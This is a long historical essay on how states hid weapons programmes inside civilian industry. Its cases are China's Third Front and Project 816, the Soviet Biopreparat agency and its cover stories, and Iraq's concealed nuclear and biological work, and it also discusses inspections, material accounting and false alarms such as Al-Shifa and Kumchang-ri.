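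About 15 million people worked on China's Third Front, and nearly 400 state enterprises moved inland from the coast. *Industrialization from Scratch* (Fan and Zou 2017) estimates that the region received about 40 percent of the country's industrial investment from 1964 to the mid-1970s. Planners told project managers to put plants in places that were "dispersed, hidden, close to the mountains, and when necessary, in caves". Most of the money went into steel, machinery, power and railways, which also had civilian uses. Even at the peak, from 1969 to 1971, arms production took only 11 percent of total state investment.

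The Third Front cost more than 200 billion yuan over about 15 years, according to Business Standard. Meyskens gives 20.5 billion, which looks like a misplaced decimal point, since he also says that the programme cost more than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward combined. The mountain locations raised costs. China's second big vehicle factory was spread across several valleys in Hubei province, made very few trucks there, and eventually moved to Wuhan. Naughton says in *The “Third Front” after Sixty Years* that many other plants produced nothing and that the programme brought no concrete military benefit.

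Naughton judged in *The Third Front* (1988) that the Third Front programme had done more lasting economic damage than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. According to *Third Front Railroads and Industrial Modernity* (2020), every later scholar has agreed that the programme was an economic mistake except Chris Bramall, who found that it raised living standards in Sichuan. Fan and Zou's results help reconcile the two views. Places that received more Third Front factories had larger and more productive private manufacturing two decades after the programme ended, but the same investment would probably have produced more in the better-developed east.

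The Chinese government kept this enormous programme out of published sources for more than a decade. The phrase "Third Front construction" first appeared in the *People's Daily* in January 1978, near the end of a story about a man who had fought a fire at a cotton-processing factory. Naughton came across the term in a university library in Wuhan in 1982, and built his first article from passing references he had copied onto more than a hundred index cards. Yet almost everyone in China knew roughly what was going on, because nearly everyone had taken part in some war preparations. Foreigners did not know how the hundreds of separate projects were connected.

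American intelligence could see many parts of China's industrial buildup. China had stopped publishing meaningful industrial statistics in 1961, but U-2 photographs let analysts follow new railways through remote areas from the first clearing of the ground to the finished track. Analysts found it harder to work out what a site was for. The CIA's *Suspect Advanced Weapons Related Facility 8 Shuangchengtzu, China* covers one of 18 sites that American photo interpreters had found in China and could label only as "suspect".

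Analysts could also misjudge the progress of a plant they knew about. The United States had watched the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou since about 1959, but analysts thought the main building was too small to produce material for a bomb. *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (Zhang, 2017) recounts their surprise in October 1964, when debris from China's first nuclear test showed that the bomb had used uranium. That December, a U-2 with an infrared sensor confirmed that the plant was running.

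### Project 816

In 1966 China decided to build a second plutonium plant, Project 816, inside a mountain at Fuling, near Chongqing, as a backup to the one at Jiuquan in the north-west. The area's frequent fog helped conceal the work from satellites. Construction began in February 1967 and involved more than 60,000 soldiers and scientists. The caves have a floor area of 104,000 square metres, and the main hall has nine levels with a combined height of about 70 metres.

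Digging was so slow that by 1968 the government had ordered another plutonium plant, above ground, at Guangyuan in Sichuan. Work there began in October 1969, and the reactor was running in December 1973. The underground reactor never received fuel. The government cancelled Project 816 in 1984, after spending 740 million yuan. By then workers had finished about 85 percent of the civil engineering and installed more than 60 percent of the equipment. Part of the site later became a fertiliser factory.

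The site stayed secret for many years after the project ended. China declassified it in the early 2000s and opened it to tourists in April 2010. *Subtitled Clips of China's Declassified Underground Nuclear Facility in Chongqing* (2010), from the American government's Open Source Center, translated local television reports about it. *Project 816* (Zhang and Podvig, 2010) reported that outside specialists had previously known of only two Chinese plutonium sites. American intelligence may have known more, since the plant had a 150-metre chimney on top of the mountain, but a chimney alone would not have revealed a reactor.

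Outsiders still disagree about how much plutonium the two working plants made. Zhang estimates 2.6 to 3.8 tons of weapons-grade material. NSI's *China's Historical Plutonium Production* changes his assumptions about when production slowed and stopped, and estimates 5.2 tons.

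## Biopreparat: a weapons programme inside Soviet pharmaceuticals, 1973 to 1992

The Soviet Union began hiding capacity for biological weapons inside civilian factories in the 1950s. In 1957 work started on the Berdsk Chemical Factory, near Novosibirsk in Siberia, under a decree on developing the chemical and microbiological industries. A second plant, at Omutninsk, about 150 kilometres from Kirov, followed a decree of August 1958. In the same month the defence ministry set up a technical bureau to develop more such plants and keep their military sections ready. Both factories made civilian products and could switch to military ones in an emergency, so they belonged to the same mobilisation system as the tractor works with secret orders for tanks.

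This broke no treaty at the time, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, the Soviet government treated the protocol as a promise not to use them first. The United States also had a large biological weapons programme.

### A treaty without inspectors

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, and by 1972 the United States had destroyed its stocks. Britain, which had already given up its own weapons, had proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. Its draft prohibited research as well as production and provided for on-site verification. According to Leitenberg's written statement to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), American and Soviet negotiators dropped the research ban and on-site verification from the final text.

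The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* points out that the convention has no mandatory inspections and no agency to carry them out. The Chemical Weapons Convention, concluded two decades later, has both.

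The Soviet leadership decided to violate the treaty before signing it. At the end of 1971 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a top-secret 1971 edict ordering the creation of a new agency, Biopreparat. The agency formally came into being in April 1974, under the civilian administration for the microbiological industry, and took over Berdsk and Omutninsk that June. Historians date its founding from 1971 to 1974, depending on which step they count.

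Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, did the most to win approval for the programme, but he may not have cared much about weapons. He wanted the country to catch up in genetics, which had suffered badly while Stalin and Khrushchev backed the crank agronomist Trofim Lysenko. Ovchinnikov supposedly said that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the remark is genuine, but several former weapons scientists told him and Leitenberg that Ovchinnikov mainly wanted influence and research money.

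If so, some of the founders were using the weapons programme to fund biology, which the army was using as cover. This made the cover much stronger. A second, civilian edict in 1974 called for faster development of biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. The government did want this, so anyone who asked why a new institute was being built in the woods outside Moscow could get a largely true answer.

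### Cover stories inside the institutes

Biopreparat was officially a civilian supplier of medical products, and by the late 1980s it controlled much of Soviet vaccine and antibiotic production. Its directors were mostly generals who had moved to the reserve, much as German officers had formally left the army before going to Lipetsk. The defence ministry's 15th Directorate directed and funded its weapons work, and also ran the older military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk.

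The Soviet word for a cover story was "legend", and a Biopreparat institute had more than one. A slide presentation on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's research, from the University of Maryland (2013), sets them out:

- The open legend, for neighbours and the general public, was that the institute did civilian work. Some of it did, and the slides put the civilian share at about 15 percent.
- The closed legend, for most of the staff and for officials who had to know something, was that the institute worked on defence against biological attack.
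- The truth, that it was developing weapons, was for people with a special "F" clearance. At Vector, the virus institute near Novosibirsk, 30 of the 4,200 staff had one, or about 0.7 percent.

The closed legend was clever because it explained the guards and locked doors as well as the laboratories. Defensive research is legal under the convention, and there are good reasons to keep it secret. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, gives the example of a regional official who became curious about the local institute. The official would be told that the work was defensive and therefore secret, and would probably have left satisfied, feeling that he had been trusted with a secret.

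The cover story was also partly true. The Soviet Union ran a real defensive programme, called Problem 5, through the health ministry's network of institutes for controlling plague and other dangerous diseases. Biopreparat's scientists knew about Problem 5 because it was their cover, but many scientists in the network knew nothing about the offensive programme.

The legends probably worked less by fooling the staff than by giving them something acceptable to say and a reason not to ask for more. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, said later that only someone with his mother's milk still wet on his lips could have failed to understand what the work was for. Biopreparat scientists have said, however, that nobody told them about the convention. *Pravda* reported that it had taken effect but did not print the two articles that set out what it banned. At the military institutes,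 where scientists did know about the treaty, the explanation was that the Americans were cheating too. The KGB gave similar briefings at Biopreparat, without evidence.

Some of the programme's plants made no weapons in peacetime. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of these reserve plants, which could have begun large-scale production within a year of an order. The best known, at Stepnogorsk in northern Kazakhstan, was called the Progress Scientific and Production Base. A visitor to a reserve plant in an ordinary year would have seen equipment that a vaccine or pesticide maker might own, some of it idle, as in many Soviet factories.

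### How many sites and people

*Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) gives the highest figures for Biopreparat's size, at 52 sites and at least 50,000 people, with perhaps another 15,000 at the defence ministry's own institutes. Christopher Davis worked on the subject in British defence intelligence. Rimmington (2021), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the first academic history devoted to the agency, gives 30,000 to 40,000 people, five main military-focused institutes and five dual-use production plants, along with numerous design and pilot facilities. Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, mentions more than forty sites in his memoir, *Biohazard*. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50, but his figure counts research, development and production facilities across all the ministries involved.

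The counts of sites differ partly because they include different things. Davis's count of 52 includes workshops, garages and cover operations. The staff figures are harder to reconcile, and nobody has published a complete payroll.

Sources also disagree about how much of the work was civilian. Davis says it never much exceeded 15 percent at any site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes the staff as split roughly evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes. A chemist improving a vaccine could be counted as civilian or military, since an army that plans to use a disease as a weapon also wants to protect its own soldiers from it.

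The programme was too small for outsiders to find in the Soviet accounts. Davis estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first 15 years, or about 100 million a year. That was about 0.6 percent of the false defence budget published for 1980, and between 0.1 and 0.2 percent of more realistic estimates of defence spending.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

Western governments had some early evidence. In 1975, the year the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, American newspapers reported that satellites had photographed suspected biological weapons plants in the Soviet Union. The pictures showed guarded compounds and large buildings, but many Soviet institutions had these.

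In April 1979 people began dying of anthrax in southern Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. At least 66 died. Spores had escaped from a production building in a military compound, and the wind carried them over part of the city and on to six villages.

The authorities blamed contaminated meat. A Russian account in a file released by the CIA describes warnings in the local newspapers that a hard winter had weakened the cattle and that anthrax was therefore possible. The newspapers did not mention that anyone was ill. According to the same account, the dead were mainly men of healthy age from the district around the military compound. The cover story was still plausible, because cattle get anthrax and people can catch it from contaminated meat.

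Reports of the outbreak reached the West through the Russian émigré press within months, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. The Carter and Reagan administrations formally protested six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the convention and destroying détente.

American scientists disagreed about what had happened, and Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка* notes that leading ones doubted any link to the military site. The most prominent, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought the meat story was plausible. He had pressed Nixon to give up biological weapons, and the CIA consulted him about Sverdlovsk. Between 1986 and 1988 Soviet officials presented the meat story in detail, first at a Geneva conference on the convention and then on a tour of the United States. Their main speaker was Pyotr Burgasov, formerly the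 country's chief public health doctor. He was well qualified to describe an outbreak, but he was also a general who had once helped run the military's defence against biological weapons, so he had a strong motive to lie about this one.

Meselson could not take a team to the city until 1992. They interviewed families and plotted where the victims had been on one particular day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind from the military compound. Meselson's group published these findings in 1994 and concluded that the compound was the source.

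Scientists who doubted the official accusations about Sverdlovsk look worse now than they should. In 1981 the American government accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in South-East Asia, largely on refugees' descriptions of a "yellow rain". Meselson and others showed that the yellow spots on leaf samples were very probably bee droppings, and the University of Maryland slides state flatly that the Soviet programme never produced the toxins in question. The doubters were wrong about Sverdlovsk, but the false alarm over yellow rain had given them good reason to be sceptical.

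Sverdlovsk was also a misleading clue for anyone looking for Biopreparat, because the facility there was a military institute in a closed military compound. Someone who blamed the institute for the outbreak would have learned that the army was handling anthrax in quantity, but nothing about the drug industry.

### Pasechnik and the visits of 1991

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, asked for asylum at the British embassy in Paris while in France on business. Within hours he was on his way to England. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he described a programme ten times as large as the Americans or British had estimated.

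The British and American governments kept this quiet, protesting privately in Moscow in May 1990 and saying they wanted no public discussion. Pasechnik stayed out of public view for years. Zilinskas writes that a British newspaper first identified him publicly in 1994, but Chas Bartolome (2022), in *Biopreparat*, quotes an interview Pasechnik gave to BBC television in January 1993.

Biopreparat and the commission that oversaw the Soviet arms industry drafted the answer to the protest. Biopreparat's first deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), took it to the foreign ministry. Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, told him that he knew who Alibek was and what he did. Karpov also said that nothing in the document was true, but the ministry sent a denial anyway.

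Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials raised the programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, up to fifteen times. Gorbachev denied that it existed. Leitenberg is certain from Politburo papers that Gorbachev knew it did, although military officials also habitually lied to him. Only four people are supposed to have known everything: Gorbachev, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the arms industry. Shevardnadze had to press for information about the programme while denying its existence to the Americans.

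Gorbachev agreed to an inspection, and in January 1991 British and American specialists, including Davis, secretly visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had stripped some of the laboratories and scrubbed the production tanks, and they answered awkward questions with denials. The visitors did not believe them, but they knew what to ask because Pasechnik had told them. Without his help, a team would have seen little more than clean tanks in what the Soviets called a vaccine institute.

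Alibek joined the return visit to former American weapons sites that December. By his account, he found no sign of the American programme that had been used for years to justify the Soviet one. He left for the United States in the autumn of 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

### Yeltsin's admission and the trilateral talks

Early in 1992, under American pressure, Boris Yeltsin, the leader of newly independent Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme. On 11 April he signed a decree ending it. He promised to dismiss the officials who had been in charge, some of whom had just advised him to continue the programme, but he never dismissed them.

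Later in 1992 another defector came from Pasechnik's old institute, and Britain and the United States declared that the work had not stopped. In September Russia signed the Trilateral Statement with both countries, acknowledging the violation and promising access to its military biological sites.

Western teams visited more civilian sites over the next two years but never entered the military ones. Russian negotiators insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before anyone could enter a military institute, claiming that the lack of such rules had led Western visitors to make false accusations. Because the agreement was reciprocal, they also demanded access to American military medical laboratories in other countries. The talks had failed by 1996, despite repeated appeals to Yeltsin from President Clinton and his officials. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin had simply lost interest.

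Russia's behaviour looks much more like stalling than caution. Russia had just confessed to twenty years of cheating, and its negotiators reversed concessions that their own foreign ministry had already made. Still, on Coe and Vaynman's argument, even an honest military institute might want firm rules first.

### Why exposure took fifteen years

Biopreparat was about fifteen years old when Pasechnik defected. Its existence had never been secret, and foreign companies did business with it, but it hid the purpose of its work and how far that work had progressed.

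Vaccine makers and biological weapons institutes both need fermenters, sealed laboratories and animal houses, so a satellite photograph of these would have given little evidence of which kind of site it showed. Material accounting would not have helped either, because a laboratory can grow a new stock of microbes from a very small sample, and inspectors would have had no fixed quantity to check against.

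Davis puts much of the blame on Western governments. He writes that after 1972 they closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let people with technical knowledge retire. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis calls this nuclear blindness, the belief that only a weapon's explosive power matters. In an interview for Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, he recalled considerable worry in Whitehall in the 1980s about Soviet compliance, and many efforts to play it down.

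Davis was one of the experts whose warnings went unheeded, so he isn't a neutral judge. Better-staffed desks would surely have taken Sverdlovsk more seriously. But they could probably have done little about Biopreparat, because the evidence they lacked was inside the buildings, and only someone who had worked there could supply it.

Most of the staff did not know the full story, and those who did seldom travelled, so very few had a chance to defect. Pasechnik could get to Paris because the civilian cover that had protected the programme for fifteen years also gave him, as director of an institute, ordinary reasons to deal with foreign companies.

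Inspections might have shortened this, though the evidence is mixed. The visitors of 1991 got inside but could not get an admission. But in November 1986, three years before anyone defected, the Politburo began discussing the destruction of its biological stockpiles because negotiations on chemical weapons had raised the prospect of foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. This led to a plan to destroy the weapons, but the military obtained one extension after another, destruction seems to have started only in late 1989, and advanced research never stopped.

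### American disinformation

The United States may have encouraged the Soviet programme while failing to detect it. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to suggest that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year, a few months before the Central Committee approved the expansion of the Soviet programme.

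The University of Maryland slides discuss the false stories among the possible reasons for the Soviet decision, but Leitenberg concluded in his statement to Congress that the stories had not affected the decision. He found no mention of them in the Central Committee papers he had seen, and none of the people he interviewed had heard of them. Soviet intelligence also never located the supposed American programme.

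His conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. The papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what they omit is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971, and the people who made that decision left no public account of it. Soviet officials could also have distrusted Nixon without the disinformation. In August 1972 a delegation under the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre. The conversion had hardly begun, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. The disinformation probably gave advocates of the programme, at most, another argument for something they already wanted.

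### How far to trust the accounts

Alibek is the most vivid witness, but his claims need the most checking. He was first deputy head of Biopreparat from 1988 to 1992, and his account of its organisation and cover agrees well with other sources. He is less reliable on military matters. He helped to spread the story that Soviet troops used a biological weapon at Stalingrad in 1942, which the University of Maryland slides reject. The slides also dispute his account of long-range missiles with biological warheads. He did not mention such missiles when American officials first debriefed him, and according to the slides, work on one such missile began in the 1970s but was never completed. Davis, writing in 1999, thought the missiles had been ready before 1985, but Leitenberg found no evidence for them.

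Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history draws on the widest range of sources. According to CISSM, Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland, it uses interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified British and American documents. But most of the scientists interviewed came from Biopreparat, and even its managers were not cleared to know how leaders made decisions or how the army planned to use the weapons.

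Rimmington's *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* draws on Russian state archives and on interviews with British bioscience companies that dealt with Biopreparat. This makes it the best guide to how Biopreparat operated as part of an industry. For the weapons themselves, Rimmington refers readers to Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Both accounts agree with Alibek's on the main point, that a nominally civilian agency did weapons work on a very large scale. Where the three conflict about the armed forces, Alibek's deserves the least weight.

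### The military side

Foreign aid programmes paid to convert Biopreparat's sites in the 1990s, and the donors could see that the work there had become civilian. Nothing similar happened at the three main defence ministry institutes, which were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, as quoted in Theriot's review of their book, believe that the ministry kept a "residual ability" to maintain an offensive programme, but they do not claim to know whether it has used that ability. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, the Russian government has withdrawn Yeltsin's admission and maintained that all the Soviet work was defensive.

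Historians also don't know what the weapons were for. The known delivery systems could have reached no part of the United States except Alaska, which suggests the target was Europe or China, but no war plan has been found. Between 1990 and 1993 American researchers interviewed senior Soviet strategists at length about nuclear, chemical and conventional war. Zilinskas searched the two resulting volumes and did not find the word "biological" in either.

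Even the relative size of the military side is uncertain. Davis's figures put its staff at less than a third of Biopreparat's, but Zilinskas in 2006 called it the larger and more important part of the programme.

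## Iraq, Iran and the search for disguised plants, 1981 to 2026

No foreign inspector entered a Biopreparat site until a defector had described the programme, but Iraq hid a large uranium enrichment programme while inspectors were visiting twice a year.

Iraq was a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had to declare its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check it. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak research reactor at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. According to Physics Today, Iraqi officials later said the raid led to their decision to enrich uranium in secret.

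### What the regular inspections missed

The IAEA's inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s. According to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992), they checked two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Demetrius Perricos led the first inspection after the Gulf War of 1991. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, an American government laboratory, he recalls that escorts took the earlier inspectors to two or three buildings, and that earth banks 30 to 40 metres high hid much of the rest. The banks were there to protect Tuwaitha from air attack, a reasonable precaution after the air strike on the site in 1981.

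Iraq's main enrichment plant was at Tarmiya, which it later declared to inspectors as a factory for electrical transformers. Iraq was preparing a duplicate on a remote plateau at Ash Sharqat. Neither site was on the IAEA's inspection list, because Iraq had never declared any nuclear material there.

Iraq's defeat in 1991 gave inspectors far greater powers. In April the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and sent the IAEA to check. It also created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. In its first declaration, Iraq denied having any material usable in a nuclear weapon.

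The first team arrived in May. Iraqi staff readily showed it where they had buried the reactor fuel that the IAEA already knew about. But the equipment was gone from the other buildings. Somebody had wrecked some of them further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the traces. At Tarmiya the inspectors noticed that the site had needed far more electricity than a transformer factory would, and they took photographs.

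Those photographs went to veterans of the Manhattan Project, who recognised from the layout that Tarmiya was a modern version of the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge. One of them sorted the pictures into two piles, one for the building that would begin the enrichment and one for the building that would finish it. Few younger specialists would have known what to look for, because the United States had abandoned the method after the war and many considered it obsolete.

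Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left. The second team went to a military camp to find the discs, but guards kept it out for three days, and by then the discs were gone. The team then made an unannounced visit to another camp. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, some visibly carrying the magnets from the enrichment plant.

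On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium that it had never reported. In his covering letter, which the Iraq Inquiry quotes, the foreign minister still called the programme "peaceful". In September inspectors found weapon design papers in Baghdad, and Iraqi authorities held the inspectors in a car park for several days to get the papers back.

The programme had stayed hidden for most of a decade, and would probably have stayed hidden longer without the war. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. This may overstate its progress, because Tarmiya had barely begun to operate when the war started, but the inspectors had not known the plant existed.

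### Seventeen missing tonnes

The biological programme took longer to expose, although UNSCOM inspected its main factory, Al Hakam, in 1991. Iraq had built the plant in 1988 as a weapons site. According to the United Nations (2003), the Iraqis had removed the obvious signs of weapons work by the time inspectors arrived and were using the equipment to make, or try to make, yeast for animal feed. The plant expanded over the next four years. By early 1995 UNSCOM had 16 cameras there, all filming civilian operations.

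The inspectors made more progress with import records. Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, and hospitals use small amounts of it to identify infections. Iraq acknowledged importing a very large quantity in 1988 and attributed it to a one-off mistake in ordering for hospitals. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), dated 10 April, contains the figures to test this:

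| Item | Tonnes |
| --- | --- |
| Imported in 1988 | about 39 |
| Hospital use per year, 1987 to 1994 | less than 0.2 |
| Most that hospitals could use in the five years before it expired | 1 |
| Found in storage | about 22 |
| Missing | about 17 |

At the hospitals' rate of use, the imports would have lasted about 195 years. The missing part alone would have lasted 85.

A small error could invalidate similar calculations about Soviet arms production, but the Iraqi gap was too large for a small error to explain. Even if hospitals had used five times as much as Iraq declared, they would have used only 5 tonnes in five years, leaving 12 tonnes unexplained.

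Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of medium to regional hospitals, where rioters destroyed all of it and the records after the Gulf War. None had gone to Baghdad, where there were no riots. Nobody had sent the looted hospitals more, although plenty remained in store. The medium had also arrived in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals buy packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils quickly once opened, and the health ministry had kept ordering small packs through its own import office. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

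Al Hakam itself was also odd for a feed plant. Its animal house had costly air filters of the kind laboratories use to contain infections, and no foreign supplier had ever visited the plant. Iraq had falsified the paperwork for one piece of equipment to name another site as its destination. When inspectors asked for one building's ventilation plan, they were told that page was lost.

UNSCOM told the Security Council in that April report that there was a high risk Iraq had bought the materials, and used some of them, to make biological weapons. On 1 July Iraq admitted to producing biological agents at Al Hakam but denied putting them into weapons. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan on 8 August. Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents into weapons, and led inspectors to a huge collection of documents at Kamel's farm.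 The defection revealed much about the programme's size and progress, but inspectors had already used the accounts to disprove the cover story. UNSCOM had Al Hakam demolished in 1996.

Material accounting worked in Iraq, as it could not have with Biopreparat, because Iraq had to buy growth medium abroad and the foreign sellers kept invoices. For similar reasons, proposals for tracking AI chips usually begin with sales and imports. But the method cannot show what happened to missing material. Iraq never fully accounted for its growth medium, and the gap became an issue again in 2003.

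### The Additional Protocol

Before 1991 the IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" of an undeclared place, but asking amounted to a public accusation. When it demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) traces the Additional Protocol to the Iraqi and North Korean cases. The IAEA's board approved the protocol's model text in May 1997, and each state decides whether to adopt it.

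The older agreements required a state to declare its nuclear material and the plants that handled it. A state with a protocol must also report on its uranium mines, factories that make items such as centrifuge parts, research that involves no nuclear material, and every building at a nuclear site. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to explain the other three-quarters of Tuwaitha.

Inspectors also gained access to more places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already visiting. They can ask to take environmental samples at locations the state has never declared. The state may shield commercial secrets, and if it cannot admit inspectors to the exact location, it must try to meet their request another way, perhaps by giving them access nearby. These allowances make a visit less accusatory, which is probably as important as the legal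 right to ask for one.

Environmental sampling means wiping surfaces with a cloth and searching the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants shed tiny amounts of material that are extremely hard to clean up, and the composition of a single particle can show how enriched the uranium was. The IAEA began taking such samples at declared plants in 1996. Several laboratories can test samples from the same visit, so one contaminated cloth or careless technician is unlikely to determine the result.

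### A soil sample from Khartoum

The United States had much weaker evidence when it fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, on 20 August 1998. Thirteen days earlier, al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing more than 200 people. American officials said the factory was involved in making a chemical for VX nerve gas and had ties to Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Sudan. The attack killed a night watchman and destroyed one of the country's main producers of medicines.

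The physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had secretly collected near the factory months earlier. A laboratory reported finding a chemical that officials said was used to make VX and had no commercial use. Outside chemists objected that the test might have confused it with a similar compound from a farm chemical. Nobody could repeat the test because there was no second sample from an independent collector.

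Suppose, with invented figures, that one suspicious factory in 50 makes weapons chemicals, and that the test detects every one of these but also gives a positive result at one in 20 of the others. After one positive result, the chance that a factory makes weapons chemicals is only about 29 percent. A second, fully independent positive result would raise it to about 89 percent.

Other parts of the American case soon failed. Officials first said the plant made no medicines, though foreign visitors had seen it making them and the UN had approved a contract for it to supply Iraq with veterinary drugs. Officials also had not known that Salah Idris, a Sudanese-born businessman, had bought the plant that spring. The United States froze his bank accounts, then released the money in 1999 instead of defending the freeze in court. A chemist working for Idris's lawyers found no trace of the substance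 in samples from the ruins. Idris was paying for the tests, but the United States opposed a UN investigation that might have replaced them.

Several officials of the time have continued to defend the strike. No evidence that the factory made weapons has emerged since, and it is reasonable to call the case a false alarm. Iraq and the Soviet Union had both disguised weapons plants as civilian ones, which must have made it easier to believe that a drug factory had a secret purpose.

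### Empty tunnels in North Korea

That month the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence had found a huge underground complex in North Korea. Thousands of people were digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from the nuclear centre at Yongbyon. In 1994 North Korea had agreed to freeze its plutonium production at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Some analysts thought the tunnels would hold a replacement for the frozen facilities.

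North Korea called the site civilian and at one point demanded $300 million to let Americans see it. After months of talks, it agreed to visits. The United States promised more food aid at about the same time but denied that this was a payment. An American team went in May 1999 and found a large network of empty, unfinished tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site contained neither a reactor nor a plant for extracting plutonium, and was not suitable for either. A second visit in 2000 found no significant change.

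The first visit took place nine months after the newspaper report. By then, a team looking for documents or laboratory equipment could have learned little, as UNSCOM had found in Iraq. But a reactor needs halls of a certain size, cooling and heavy power lines, and nobody can quickly remove those from a mountain under satellite surveillance. The inspectors could therefore rule out a reactor, though they never learned what the tunnels were for, and the State Department would not exclude some other nuclear use.

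North Korea was cheating even though the mountain at Kumchang-ri had been cleared of suspicion. By the early 2000s it was working on uranium enrichment elsewhere. In November 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall with some 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, inside a former reactor-fuel plant that outsiders had been photographing for years.

### Iraq's denials, 2002 to 2003

UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not resume work for almost four years. During that time, the IAEA could only check once a year on uranium it had already sealed, according to an agency report reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The report also listed as an open question the lack of evidence that Iraq had definitively given up its nuclear programme, though it is hard to know what such evidence would have looked like.

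American intelligence concluded in October 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The nuclear case relied heavily on imported aluminium tubes, which some analysts thought were for centrifuges. The American government also cited reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Niger. Much of the biological case came from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had never been able to question properly. He described laboratories mounted on trucks.

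Inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections before the war. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that documents about the uranium deal were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

The biological and chemical inspectors, now called UNMOVIC, could not be as definite. UNMOVIC explained at the time that its list of unresolved issues started from UNSCOM's 1999 report on material balances. One item was about 650 kilograms of growth medium that Iraq had once acknowledged importing but left out of its new declaration. That was less than 2 percent of the 1988 imports, but after Al Hakam nobody was inclined to overlook it. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, warned that unaccounted items did not necessarily exist, but many people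 in Washington and London assumed they did.

A postwar American search found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, largely in secret and with poor records, and had not restarted production. Soldiers found chemical shells from before 1991, many corroded, but no active programme. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up his story.

Hussein Kamel told UN officials in August 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons. In 2002, American leaders cited his defection as proof that inspectors could miss a programme, but his account of the destruction became public only shortly before the invasion.

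Iraq's denials in 2002 had almost no value as evidence, because it would have denied having weapons whether or not it had them. Documents might have helped, but Iraq had already given inspectors false ones. Its earlier lies had also made analysts more inclined to believe it had weapons, so they took weak signs as confirmation. Saddam made this worse by staying somewhat ambiguous, apparently because he did not want Iran to know how weak he was.

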